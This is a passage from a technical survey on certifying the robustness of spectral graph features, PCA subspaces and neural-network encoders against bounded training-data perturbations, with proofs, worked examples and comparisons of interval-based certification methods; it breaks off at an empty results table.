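where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and i runs from 2 to k + 1 in both sums. Now let rⱼ = ‖Uᵀvⱼ⁻‖², which is the share of vⱼ⁻ that lies in the perturbed span. Each rⱼ is between 0 and 1, and they add up to k over all j ≥ 2. Whatever share the first k of these eigenvectors lose, the later ones therefore gain, and the amount is

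s = Σ (1 − rⱼ) over j = 2, …, k + 1 = Σ rⱼ over j ≥ k + 2.

This s is also Σ sin² θᵢ, where the θᵢ are the principal angles between the perturbed span and the span of v₂⁻ to vₖ₊₁⁻. Each unit of share that moves from the first group to the later one raises the cost by at least λₖ₊₂⁻ − λₖ₊₁⁻, so

tr(UᵀL⁻U) ≥ Σ λᵢ⁻ + (λₖ₊₂⁻ − λₖ₊₁⁻) · s.

Combining the two inequalities gives the trace version:

Σ sin² θᵢ ≤ Σ (λᵢ⁺ − λᵢ⁻) / (λₖ₊₂⁻ − λₖ₊₁⁻), with the sum on the right over i = 2, …, k + 1.

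If the eigengap is positive, the right side is 0 when ε = 0. For k = 1, the bound is the inequality β² ≤ r from the proof of Theorem 1. The square root of Σ sin² θᵢ is a distance between subspaces, so the distance between the clean and perturbed spans is at most twice the square root of the right side. For orthonormal features, this distance equals the error left after choosing the best M.

Suppose the three-clique graph gains 50 edges between C and the other two cliques at T + 2ε. Each new edge adds at most 0.02 to the numerator of the trace version, which sums over the two features, so the numerator is at most 1. The eigengap is 100 − 20 = 80. The trace version therefore bounds the distance to the T − 2ε span by √(1/80) = 0.112 and the distance between the clean and perturbed spans by 0.224. The bound from Theorem 2 is still at least 1.79.

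This calculation did not require solving an eigenvalue problem on G⁺, and none is needed in general. The numerator is at most the sum, over the edges that G⁺ adds to G⁻, of the squared distance between the feature vectors (v₂⁻, …, vₖ₊₁⁻) of the two endpoints. An added edge inside a cluster therefore adds almost nothing to this sum, and the largest terms come from the pairs of points that weaken the certificate most. The trace version also works for the two-clique example with the outlier. With k = 2, the second feature accounts for the isolated point, and the eigengap is 100 again.

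### Weighted edges

With a hard threshold, an edge appears or disappears all at once. If no pair of points is exactly T apart, the certificate is zero for small enough ε, then jumps each time another pair's distance falls between T − 2ε and T + 2ε as ε grows. A dataset of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs, so the first jump usually happens at a small ε.

Ageev and Aizenbud (2026), in *Spectral Stability and Convergence of the Unnormalized Graph Laplacian*, replace the threshold with a weight that falls gradually to zero as the distance grows to a bandwidth h. Evaluating the weight at the clean distance plus and minus 2ε gives two weighted graphs that bracket every perturbed graph, just as G⁻ and G⁺ do. Their trace argument bounds the change in the subspace using the largest cost difference between the two graphs on any unit vector in the lower graph's span, instead of the eigenvalue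 differences. The argument multiplies this maximum by the number of eigenvectors, so the numerator is never smaller than the one obtained from the eigenvalue differences.

Their main theorem assumes that the clean points are random samples from a smooth surface and that h shrinks slowly enough as n grows. Then, with high probability, the first eigenvalues change by at most a constant times ε/h, and the projection onto the first eigenvectors changes by at most a constant times √(ε/h). The projection bound requires a gap after the last eigenvalue used, but eigenvalues before the gap may coincide. The probability is only over the draw of the clean points, and the bound holds simultaneously for all displacements of size up to ε, including those chosen maliciously.

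The constants in the theorem contain a factor that nobody can evaluate, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for a given dataset. The intermediate bound does, because it holds for every set of points with a positive eigengap in the lower graph and depends only on the two bracketing graphs. Ageev and Aizenbud computed such bounds for points on a circle and on a sphere. They then displaced the points in ways designed to change an eigenvalue as much as possible, and the change was 14 to 16 percent of the eigenvalue bound on the circle and 18 to 20 percent on the sphere. They do not claim that the square root in the projection bound is the best possible.

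The bracketing argument fails for the normalized Laplacian D^(−1/2)LD^(−1/2), which many clustering programs use and which Garg and colleagues use in their experiments. Adding an edge also raises the degrees that this matrix divides by, so its eigenvalues can fall. For example, a path of three points has normalized eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, and closing it into a triangle changes them to 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The third eigenvalue drops, which contradicts the ordering in the first step of the proof. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't certify features from a normalized Laplacian, even though its formula still gives a number for normalized eigenvalues.

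### Computing time and cheaper graphs

Garg and colleagues name two computationally demanding steps, computing the distances between all pairs of points and finding eigenvectors of the Laplacian. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, the distances take about 4 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, and a full eigenvalue decomposition takes on the order of n³ = 10¹². An ordinary workstation can do both. A million images have 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a full matrix of distances would fill several terabytes. Computing the certificate adds little work because it reuses the distances and needs only the first k + 2 eigenvalues of G⁻ and the first k + 1 of G⁺, which iterative methods can find without a full decomposition.

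The eigenvector step becomes cheaper if the graph has fewer edges. *Spectral Sparsification of Graphs* (2008) contains a proof that every graph has a sparsifier, a weighted graph with nearly linear size whose quadratic form approximates the original for every vector, and an algorithm that finds one in time nearly proportional to the number of edges. Sparsifiers fit the bracketing proof well, because the proof uses only inequalities between quadratic forms. Suppose the features come from a sparsifier whose form is always within a fraction a of the true one. Then (1 − a)L⁻ and (1 + a)L⁺ bracket its Laplacian, and the ratio in Theorem 1 becomes

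((1 + a)λ₂⁺ − (1 − a)λ₂⁻) / ((1 − a)(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)).

For the two cliques and a = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.283 to 0.313. The bound loosens more when λ₂ is not zero, because its numerator is then at least 2aλ₂, however small ε is. The sparsifier must also be accurate on every perturbed dataset, so if the algorithm is randomized, the certificate holds only when the sampling succeeds.

Sparsification starts from a list of edges, and producing that list still requires all the pairwise distances. *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs* (2020) gives an almost linear-time method of sparsifying graphs whose weights are multiplicatively Lipschitz functions of distance (roughly, multiplying a distance by a constant changes the weight by at most a constant factor). It also gives hardness results for functions without this property. A hard threshold, where the weight falls from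 1 to 0 at T, lacks the property, as does any other weight that reaches zero at a finite bandwidth. The weight 1/(1 + (distance/h)²) has the property and never increases with distance, so the bracketing proof applies. Someone who can choose the graph could therefore use this weight and keep both the certificate and the fast algorithm.

Clustering fewer points also saves time. *Approximating Spectral Clustering via Sampling* (2019) reviews KASP, which uses k-means to replace the n points with m representatives and then clusters only those. This takes on the order of mdnt + m³ operations for t rounds of k-means in d dimensions. With 500 representatives, the cubic term falls from 10¹² to about 10⁸. The paper also reports that the share of points that change cluster after a small perturbation is at most a constant times the Frobenius norm of the change in the Laplacian, but it does not state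 the constant.

Theorem 1 applies to the smaller graph of representatives as long as every point stays with its representative. Each representative is then an average of points that move by at most ε, so it also moves by at most ε. But k-means can reassign points after an arbitrarily small change in the data, and a representative may then move much further than ε. Certifying the shortcut would therefore require either proving that no allowed perturbation changes the assignments or choosing the representatives without using the training data.

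## Certifying principal components under a total perturbation budget

The graph features in the previous section exist only for members of the dataset, whereas PCA learns a function that accepts any input. Li and colleagues write the n training points as the columns of a d × n matrix X, so PCA finds the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. (In the four-point example the points were rows, and the matrix was XᵀX.) The singular value decomposition splits X into a sum,

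X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the singular values σᵢ decrease, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, and the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per training point. The square σᵢ² is the i-th eigenvalue of XXᵀ and measures the spread of the points along uᵢ. PCA keeps u₁ to uₖ as the columns of a matrix U, and the feature vector of an input x is Uᵀx. The map is linear, and the training data enter only through U.

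When σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are close, as in the earlier 2 × 2 example, a small change in the data can rotate the subspace a lot by mixing uₖ with uₖ₊₁ or swapping them. A certificate here is an upper bound on the largest principal angle θ between the clean and perturbed subspaces that holds for every change ΔX with ‖ΔX‖F ≤ η.

A bound θ on the largest angle between the original and perturbed subspaces gives a fixed-input certificate. The projection of an unchanged input x onto the subspace moves by at most sin θ·‖x‖, and its feature vector moves by at most 2 sin(θ/2)·‖x‖ after the best rotation. If x is a training point that itself moves by at most ε, adding ε to either bound gives an in-sample certificate.

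### The standard certificate

Most PCA certificates bound the change in XXᵀ and then apply the Davis–Kahan theorem. Write X′ = X + ΔX and multiply out:

X′X′ᵀ − XXᵀ = X ΔXᵀ + ΔX Xᵀ + ΔX ΔXᵀ.

The spectral norm of X is σ₁ and that of ΔX is at most η, so the change E in XXᵀ has spectral norm at most 2σ₁η + η².

Let U′⊥ hold the perturbed eigenvectors that PCA leaves out, and let C = U′⊥ᵀU. The spectral norm of C is sin θ, since C measures how much of the old subspace lies outside the new one. The definition of an eigenvector gives U′⊥ᵀEU = Λ′⊥C − CΛ, where Λ holds the clean eigenvalues that PCA keeps and Λ′⊥ the perturbed ones it leaves out. The term CΛ has norm at least σₖ² sin θ. The term Λ′⊥C has norm at most λ′ₖ₊₁ sin θ, where λ′ₖ₊₁ is the largest perturbed eigenvalue left out. Therefore

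sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σₖ² − λ′ₖ₊₁).

The theorem requires both matrices to be symmetric and the gap in the denominator to be positive. It also requires an interval that contains all the kept eigenvalues and none of the left-out ones, or all the left-out ones and none of the kept ones. PCA meets this last condition when it keeps the top k. For sets of eigenvalues that interleave, *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) gives a version with an extra factor of π/2, which is the best possible constant in that case.

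The gap contains a perturbed eigenvalue, which nobody knows in advance. By Weyl's inequality for singular values, σₖ₊₁ rises by at most η, so the certificate becomes

sin θ ≤ (2σ₁η + η²) / (σₖ² − (σₖ₊₁ + η)²),

as long as the denominator is positive.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, remove the perturbed eigenvalue from the gap, but their bound gains a factor of 2. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025), on PCA that also protects individual records, uses their result in the form sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁), where both eigenvalues are clean. Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, uses the same bound with the Frobenius norm of E to judge whether PCA on synthetic data would find the same subspace as PCA on real data. The bound can be much larger than the true sine. In one of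 Riasat's examples, the real data have covariance matrix diag(3, 1), and the synthetic data add an off-diagonal covariance t. For t = 0.5, the Frobenius bound on the sine is 0.71 and the spectral bound is 0.5, but the leading direction turns by only 13.3 degrees, a sine of 0.23.

### Wedin's theorem

Wedin's theorem works on X directly, so nothing has to be squared. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) uses it for this reason on matrices that are rectangular, where Davis–Kahan does not apply. If ‖ΔX‖ < σₖ − σₖ₊₁, then

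sin θ ≤ max(‖ΔXᵀU‖, ‖ΔX V‖) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖ΔX‖) ≤ η / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − η),

where V holds v₁ to vₖ and the last step needs η < σₖ − σₖ₊₁.

The same bound covers the subspace spanned by V, which matters for in-sample features because the columns of V are the training points' PCA features, each rescaled to length one over the dataset. According to *Principal component analysis for big data* (2018), Cai and Zhang later proved separate bounds for the two subspaces, which helps when one is more stable than the other.

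The proof in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* rests on an identity that is worth having on its own:

U′⊥ᵀU = Σ′⊥ V′⊥ᵀV Σ⁻¹ − U′⊥ᵀ ΔX V Σ⁻¹.

Here Σ contains the kept clean singular values, Σ′⊥ contains the left-out perturbed ones, and V′⊥ contains the left-out perturbed singular vectors on the V side. The first term on the right couples the two subspaces, so U can turn further if V has turned too. If all the left-out singular values are zero after the attack, this term vanishes and the bound becomes sin θ ≤ η/σₖ.

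### The exact worst case when nothing is left out

Suppose that X has full column rank, so that n ≤ d and all n singular values are positive, and that PCA keeps all n directions. Li and colleagues mention the early stages of online PCA, when few samples have arrived, as a case where this happens. For changes of rank one, meaning ΔX = abᵀ for two vectors a and b, they prove that the largest angle an attacker can cause is

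θ* = arcsin(η/σₙ) if η ≤ σₙ, and 90° if η > σₙ.

This needs d > n, since otherwise the subspace is the whole input space and cannot turn.

The derivation scales b to length one and splits a into a part inside the span of the data and a part of length c outside it. A formula for how a rank-one change affects the span then gives the angle in terms of a and b. The attacker does best with b = vₙ, which aims the change at the weakest direction, and with the inside part of a equal to −h·uₙ, which weakens that direction further. The tangent of the angle is then c/(σₙ − h), and the budget requires c² + h² ≤ η².

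In the plane spanned by uₙ and the new outside direction, the clean data have a vector of length σₙ along uₙ. The attacker can move the vector's tip anywhere within a circle of radius η around its original position. The vector turns the most when it lies along a line through the origin tangent to this circle, and the sine of the angle it turns is then η/σₙ. The attacker achieves this with h = η²/σₙ and c = η√(1 − η²/σₙ²).

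A certificate must cover changes of every rank, and in this case it does. If η < σₙ, X′ still has rank n, so the directions left out have no spread and Σ′⊥ is zero. The identity above then gives sin θ ≤ η/σₙ for every ΔX within the budget. The rank-one attack reaches that value, so the bound is tight.

Data centred on their own mean never have full column rank, because their columns sum to the zero vector. If the learner recomputes the mean after the attack, the result still holds with the last nonzero singular value in place of σₙ, because subtracting the mean cannot increase the Frobenius norm of ΔX. If the attacker changes data that have already been centred, and the learner does not centre them again, the general formula below applies with σₖ₊₁ = 0.

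### A worked case, and a factor of six

If 100 uncentred points in more than 100 dimensions have σ₁ = 30 and σₙ = 10, and each point can move by at most ε = 0.1, the total budget is η = √100 × 0.1 = 1. In the exact worst case, the angle has sine 1/10, which is 5.7 degrees.

To apply Davis–Kahan, we bound the change in XXᵀ by 2 × 30 × 1 + 1² = 61. The left-out eigenvalues are zero before and after the attack, so the gap is σₙ² = 100. The certificate therefore bounds the sine of the angle by 61/100 = 0.61, which corresponds to 37.6 degrees. This bound on the sine is valid but about six times too large.

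The ratio of the two bounds is (2σ₁ + η)/σₙ = 6.1. The numerator of the Davis–Kahan bound, 61, is the largest possible change in XXᵀ, which comes from stretching the data along u₁ and doesn't turn the subspace at all. The denominator, 100, is for uₙ, the direction that is easiest to turn. No single attack both changes XXᵀ by 61 and turns uₙ. The optimal attack on uₙ changes XXᵀ by only 10.5 in spectral norm, and with that value the Davis–Kahan bound is 0.105. So almost all of the looseness comes from bounding ‖E‖ over all attacks separately from the angle, and very little comes from the theorem.

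The factor grows with σ₁/σₙ. With σ₁ = 300, the exact answer would still be 0.1, but the standard certificate would be 6.01, which is vacuous. Uncentred data often have a very large σ₁ because the mean dominates the first direction. Even with σ₁ = 30, Davis–Kahan certifies nothing beyond η = 1.62, although the subspace cannot rotate by 90 degrees until η = 10.

The versions that use only clean eigenvalues give weaker bounds. The factor of 2 in the theorem of Yu and colleagues raises the bound from 0.61 to 1.22, which is vacuous. Their statement for data matrices also needs a correction. It sets the squared singular value after the last nonzero one to −∞, which makes the gap infinite and the bound zero when PCA keeps every nonzero direction. The exact result contradicts this. That squared singular value has to be 0 whenever the input space has more dimensions than PCA keeps. A corollary in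 *Spectral Methods for Data Science* has a smaller constant, √2, but requires ‖E‖ to be below 29 percent of the gap, and here it is 61 percent.

The figure of 0.1 is exact for the total budget of 1, but it is only an upper bound when each point may move by at most 0.1. The optimal attack moves point j by η times the size of the j-th entry of vₙ. It respects the limit per point only if all the entries have size 0.1.

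### The general optimum

PCA usually leaves out directions that have some spread. An attacker can then shrink σₖ and raise σₖ₊₁ at the same time, each by η/√2. The two values meet once

η ≥ (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)/√2,

and from then on the worst-case angle is 90 degrees. The second attack on the four points in the first section is an instance. The singular values there are 2.83 and 1.41, so the threshold is exactly 1, and moving all four points by 0.5 uses exactly that budget.

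For smaller budgets, Li and colleagues obtain the optimum through a chain of intermediate quantities, which simplify to

sin 2θ* = 2η √(σₖ² + σₖ₊₁² − η²) / (σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²), with θ* below 45°.

Only the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values matter. As η approaches the threshold, the right side approaches 1 and the angle approaches 45 degrees, then jumps to 90. A certificate between 45 and 90 degrees is never the best possible, because either the budget is below the threshold and a smaller angle holds, or the attacker can reach 90 degrees.

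The upper bound has a direct proof. Let θ be the largest principal angle after the attack. There are unit vectors p in the old subspace and e perpendicular to it such that q = cos θ·p + sin θ·e lies in the new subspace and q′ = −sin θ·p + cos θ·e is perpendicular to the new subspace. The new subspace consists of singular directions of X′, so X′ᵀq and X′ᵀq′ are perpendicular. Before the attack, the inner product of Xᵀq and Xᵀq′ has size at least ½ sin 2θ·(σₖ² − σₖ₊₁²), and the attacker must use some of the perturbation budget to reduce it to zero.

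Two vectors s and s′ are perpendicular exactly when s + s′ and s − s′ have equal length, so the smallest total squared change that makes them perpendicular is (‖s + s′‖ − ‖s − s′‖)²/4. For the vectors Xᵀq and Xᵀq′, this quantity is smallest when p = uₖ and e = uₖ₊₁, and setting it equal to η² gives the formula. A bound on sin 2θ also allows angles above 45 degrees, so these must be ruled out separately. If the attack is applied gradually and stays below the threshold, σₖ and σₖ₊₁ remain distinct throughout, so the angle grows continuously from zero. It cannot pass 45 degrees, because sin 2θ would equal 1 there.

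The same reasoning makes a neglected theorem useful. Davis and Kahan also proved that sin 2θ ≤ 2‖E‖/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁), which uses only clean eigenvalues. Yu and colleagues think it is unlikely to help statisticians, who would first have to know that the angle is below 45 degrees. The gradual attack argument shows that it is whenever ‖E‖ is less than half the gap. In Riasat's example with t = 0.5, the theorem then certifies that the angle is at most 15 degrees, and the actual angle is 13.3 degrees.

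An attacker restricted to rank-one changes needs a budget of σₖ − σₖ₊₁ to reach 90 degrees, √2 times what an unrestricted attacker needs. In the four-point example, the smallest such attack moves the vertical points out to (0, ±2) and has size 1.41. The threshold is also higher when all n directions are kept for n points, σₙ instead of σₙ/√2, because the attacker has no spare singular value to raise.

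The table adds a second case with the same σ₁ = 30, σₖ = 10 and η = 1 as the worked example, but PCA now leaves out a direction with σₖ₊₁ = 6.

| Bound on the sine of the largest angle | Nothing left out | σₖ₊₁ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 0.100 | 0.185 |
| Wedin | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Davis–Kahan on XXᵀ | 0.61 | 1.20 (vacuous) |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.22 (vacuous) | 1.91 (vacuous) |

As the budget η shrinks, the ratio of Wedin's bound to the exact value tends to (σₖ + σₖ₊₁)/√(σₖ² + σₖ₊₁²), which is at most √2. But the bound becomes vacuous when η reaches half the gap. In the second case this happens at η = 2, while the true threshold is 2.83. Since the exact formula needs only two singular values, there is little reason to report anything else for a Frobenius budget.

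Li and colleagues also measured how the attack affects a prediction task. They used 60 gasoline samples, each with spectral intensities at 401 wavelengths, and predicted octane ratings from the first four principal components. The fit worsened on both training and test data as the budget grew. Under the attack without a rank limit, it dropped abruptly at η = (σ₄ − σ₅)/√2, the same budget at which the jump occurs according to the formula.

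### Sharper bounds and random noise

A change that hardly interacts with the leading directions turns them less than the worst case. Tran and Vu have a bound that takes this into account. For data matrices, let δ = σₖ − σₖ₊₁, and let r be the first index after which the singular values have dropped to half of σₖ or less. Let x be the largest value of |uᵢᵀ ΔX vⱼ| for i and j up to r. If 4‖ΔX‖ ≤ δ ≤ σₖ/4, then

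sin θ ≤ 24√2 · ( (‖ΔX‖/σₖ) log(6σ₁/δ) + r²x/δ ).

The bound divides the size of the whole change by σₖ instead of the gap, and divides only the interaction term x by the gap. This is a large improvement when σₖ is much larger than δ and x is much smaller than ‖ΔX‖. Random noise tends to satisfy the second condition. For a symmetric random matrix E with n = 10,000 rows and independent entries of variance 1, the spectral norm is about 200, but uᵀEv for two fixed unit vectors u and v grows only like log n.

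The inequality holds for any change, random or not, so a certificate could use it, but only with the largest x the attacker can produce. An attacker who knows the data can make x equal to η by choosing ΔX = η·uₖ₊₁vₖᵀ. The second term alone is then at least 34η/δ. Wedin's theorem gives at most 1.34η/δ under the same gap condition, so the sharper theorem's bound is at least 25 times larger against an adversary.

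Bounds that assume random noise may also fail against an attacker, who can choose any perturbation within the budget, including one that would be improbable under random noise. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) notes that the Davis–Kahan–Wedin bound holds for every perturbation, while the improvements by Vu and coauthors rely on strong interactions being improbable when the noise is random and the clean matrix has low rank.

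Suppose the 100 points in the worked case have 1,000 coordinates and ΔX is Gaussian noise with a Frobenius norm of 1. Its spectral norm is then about 0.13, so the sine of the angle is at most about 0.013, an eighth of what an attacker can achieve with the same budget. Li and colleagues drew 100,000 random changes at each budget for matrices of only 5 × 5, and even the most damaging draw turned the subspace less than the optimal attack did.

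Knowledge about what the attacker is able to change, as opposed to what noise is likely to do, can tighten a certificate safely. Suppose that PCA keeps all n directions and that the attacker controls a single known point xⱼ, which may move by ε. The identity behind Wedin's theorem then gives

sin θ ≤ ε/hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the distance from xⱼ to the span of the other points. One can compute it as 1/√gⱼ, where gⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹. This distance is never smaller than σₙ and may be much larger. If it is 25 in the worked case, moving xⱼ by 1 turns the subspace by a sine of at most 0.04 instead of 0.1. If the attacker can choose which point to move, the certificate has to use the smallest hⱼ.

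## Certifying neural encoders by bounding training

PCA has an exact worst case because its features come from a single matrix decomposition. A neural encoder learns its features over many gradient steps, and each step starts from weights that earlier training data have affected. Certifying the encoder requires bounding how far the perturbation can move the weights and how much that movement can change the features.

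### Training losses with a single optimum

The bound on the weights has a simple closed form when the training loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Write F(w, X) for the loss of the weights w on the dataset X, and ∇F for its gradient in w. On a perturbed dataset X′, strong convexity means that any two weight vectors w and w′ satisfy

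(∇F(w, X′) − ∇F(w′, X′)) · (w − w′) ≥ μ‖w − w′‖².

Suppose this holds for every allowed X′, and that moving each training point by at most ε changes the gradient by at most Lε. If w is the optimum for X and w′ is the optimum for X′, then ‖w − w′‖ ≤ Lε/μ.

To prove this, note that the gradient is zero at an optimum. Both ∇F(w′, X′) and ∇F(w, X) are therefore zero, and we can put one in place of the other:

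μ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (∇F(w, X′) − ∇F(w, X)) · (w − w′) ≤ Lε‖w − w′‖.

Dividing by μ‖w − w′‖ gives the bound. The proof uses L only at the clean optimum w, which is known after training, so L doesn't have to hold for all weights. If the feature of an input x changes by at most G per unit change in the weights, then δₓ = GLε/μ is a fixed-input certificate.

Suppose a model has one weight w and is trained on the input x = 1 with target 1 and loss ½(wx − 1)². The optimum is w = 1/x. If an attacker can move x anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the optimum ranges from 0.909 to 1.111, so it moves by at most 0.111 from its clean value of 1. The curvature is x², which is at least 0.81. The gradient at w = 1 is x(x − 1), whose size is at most 1.1|x − 1|, so L = 1.1. The certificate therefore bounds the movement by 1.1 × 0.1/0.81 = 0.136, which is about a fifth too large.

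The same bound applies to a classifier retrained on certified features. Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty of (0.01/2)‖w‖², the clean features have length at most 1, and the clean weights have length 4. The penalty makes μ at least 0.01, and L is at most 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2. If no training point's features move by more than 0.001, the weights move by at most 0.2.

Deep networks don't have strongly convex losses. For example, a network that computes w₁w₂x, trained on input 1 with target 1, has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ halfway between them. A penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) adds λ to the curvature in every direction. The lowest curvature at the origin is −1, so strong convexity would require λ > 1. But the penalized loss is then smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input. Larger networks also have many optima,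 because reordering the hidden units gives different weights with the same loss. The whole sequence of training steps determines which optimum the weights approach and how close they get before training stops.

### Carrying intervals through each gradient step

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) bound the sequence of training steps. They aim to bound the reachable set, which is all the weights that training could produce from the allowed datasets. They fix the starting weights, the order of the data and settings such as the step size, so only the perturbation varies. The exact reachable set is too complicated to compute, so they enclose it in a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper bound. Because the starting weights are fixed, the box begins as a single point.

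Each training step moves or enlarges the box that contains the weights. Every input that the attacker may change becomes an interval, xᵢ ± ε in each coordinate, and so does its label if the attacker may change labels. Interval arithmetic carries these intervals forward through the network, using the current box for the weights, and then backward through the chain rule. For each example, this gives an interval that must contain its gradient.

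The next task is to bound the average gradient over the batch, the group of b examples used in that step. If the attacker can change n of them, the method finds, for each weight separately, the n examples where an attack could raise the gradient bound most, and adds those increases to the total. The lower bound works the same way. With step size α, the new box is

w_low ← w_low − α·g_high and w_high ← w_high − α·g_low,

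where g_low and g_high are the bounds on the average gradient. If the old box contained every reachable weight vector, so does the new one, and by induction the final box contains all weights that training could produce.

Treating each weight separately makes the bound loose, since the n most damaging examples for one weight are rarely the most damaging for another. The method also allows n changed examples in every batch. A certificate for n changes in the whole dataset must therefore count the same changes in every batch, because all n could fall into any one of them.

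If the attacker may replace examples with arbitrary new ones, a single gradient could be as large as the attacker likes. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. For fixed weights, replacing n examples can then change each entry of the average gradient by at most 2nκ/b. Unlike the rest of the method, clipping changes the trained model, so the operator has to train with it from the start.

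For the forward pass, the method also extends CROWN, which bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input. CROWN tended to give tighter bounds for deep networks, but plain intervals sometimes did better for shallow, wide ones, so the method computes both and keeps the tighter bound for each quantity.

The plain interval version uses at most about four times as many arithmetic operations as ordinary training. In the paper's measurements, each training step took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as usual on three datasets and almost ten times as long on a fourth.

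### One gradient step by hand

The one-weight model shows where intervals lose accuracy. The weight starts at w = 0.5, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the target is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The gradient of ½(wx − 1)² with respect to w is (wx − 1)x, which equals 0.5x² − x at the start. It is −0.5 at x = 1 and −0.495 at both ends of the range, so the true gradient lies in [−0.5, −0.495].

Interval arithmetic puts wx in [0.45, 0.55] and wx − 1 in [−0.55, −0.45]. Multiplying by x in [0.9, 1.1] gives [−0.605, −0.405], which is 40 times as wide as the true range. The lower end comes from using x = 0.9 in wx − 1 and x = 1.1 as the multiplier, although x must have the same value in both places. After the update, the true range of w is [0.5495, 0.55], and the interval bound is [0.5405, 0.5605].

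The table continues the calculation for an attacker who chooses x once, before training.

| Gradient steps | True range of w | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5495 to 0.5500 | 0.541 to 0.561 |
| 10 | 0.796 to 0.849 | 0.671 to 0.989 |
| 20 | 0.878 to 0.998 | 0.309 to 1.534 |
| 30 | 0.901 to 1.063 | −1.025 to 2.856 |

By step 24 the interval includes zero, so the certificate no longer guarantees even the sign of the feature wx, although the true range never comes near zero.

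A second source of slack causes most of this growth. The gradient increases with w, so a real gradient step pulls a larger weight down more, or pushes it up less. For the same x, the step therefore shrinks any existing distance between two weights, multiplying it by 1 − 0.1x², which is between 0.879 and 0.919. Interval arithmetic instead combines the largest weight with the smallest gradient, so each of the first nine steps multiplies the width of the interval by 1.099 and adds another 0.02.

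*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) proves that the interval can only widen, because each step increases its radius by the step size times the radius of the gradient interval. It also finds that, in a simplified convex setting, the bounds start to diverge once the interval for the weights overlaps the set of possible optima. This happens in the example, where the upper end of the interval passes the lowest possible optimum, 0.909, at step 9, and the lower end falls from then on.

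Smaller steps don't remove the problem, because training then needs more steps. On Two-Moons, a toy dataset of two interleaved half circles, Lorenz and colleagues could guarantee correct predictions for 71 percent of test points with a step size of 0.01 and for 75 percent with a step size of 1. They attribute the improvement to faster convergence, which gives errors fewer steps to accumulate.

### From a box of weights to a feature certificate

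To obtain a fixed-input certificate, take the final box of weights and an unchanged input x, and carry intervals forward as far as the layer that outputs the features. The forward-pass formula that Sosnin and colleagues give in *Abstract Gradient Training* already bounds every hidden layer on the way to the network's output, so this requires no new theory. Each feature coordinate zⱼ gets a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ, and the certificate is

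δₓ = √(Σ max(uⱼ − zⱼ, zⱼ − lⱼ)²),

where zⱼ is the clean value. To cover a training point that itself moves, give the input an interval of ±ε as well, which makes the certificate in-sample.

In the one-weight model after ten steps, the input x = 2 has a clean feature of 1.651. The interval bound on w puts the feature between 1.342 and 1.978, so δₓ is 0.326, while the true worst-case change is 0.058. In an encoder with many features, the sum adds more slack because it combines the worst values of all coordinates, even if no single attack can produce them all. If each of 128 coordinates can move by up to 0.1, δₓ is 1.13.

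These certificates directly bound the difference between features learned from the original and perturbed data, without first aligning them by a sign change or rotation, as eigenvectors require. Alignment is unnecessary because the starting weights and data order are fixed, and these determine which hidden unit learns which feature. Because the certificate relies on fixed starting weights, it doesn't cover training from different random weights, even on clean data.

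Sosnin and colleagues note that interval and CROWN bounds tend to loosen exponentially with depth. An intermediate layer may therefore have a useful certificate even when the network's predictions do not. Sosnin and colleagues report bounds on predictions and on the loss, and the average width of the final box of weights. Neither they nor Lorenz and colleagues report a bound on features.

### Exact constraints within each step

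The hand calculation gave loose bounds because it treated repeated uses of x and w as independent. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids this by writing an entire training step as a set of constraints on shared variables. A product of a weight and an input becomes a bilinear constraint, and a ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), becomes a choice between two linear cases. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values each weight can take after the update by solving two optimization problems per weight.

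Chaining these constraints over the whole of training would be exact but would take far too much computation. MIBP-Cert therefore keeps only a box of weights after each step and builds the next step's constraints from it. In the one-weight example, this gives [0.796, 0.849] after 10 steps and [0.901, 1.063] after 30, which match the true ranges to three decimal places. The example is favourable because a box loses very little when there is only one weight. With many weights, it loses the relations between them, such as the fact that an attack can raise one weight only by lowering another.

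*Abstract Gradient Training* describes two ways to keep more of these relations. A polytope can record linear relations between weights, and mixed-integer constraints can describe the reachable set even more precisely, but the resulting optimization problems are NP-hard.

MIBP-Cert's running time rises quickly with the size of the network. On Two-Moons at ε = 0.01, one pass through the training data took 4.8 seconds for a network with 102 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. A larger ε also makes the problem harder, because more ReLUs can be either active or inactive. With batches of 100 points, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two training steps at ε = 0.01, and 174,552 at ε = 0.1.

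### What the experiments certify

All three methods have results on Two-Moons for an attacker who may move every coordinate of every training point by up to ε. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test points for which the method proves that the prediction stays correct. Lorenz and colleagues obtained the second row by running the code of Sosnin and colleagues with a network the same size as their own.

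| Certified accuracy on Two-Moons | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
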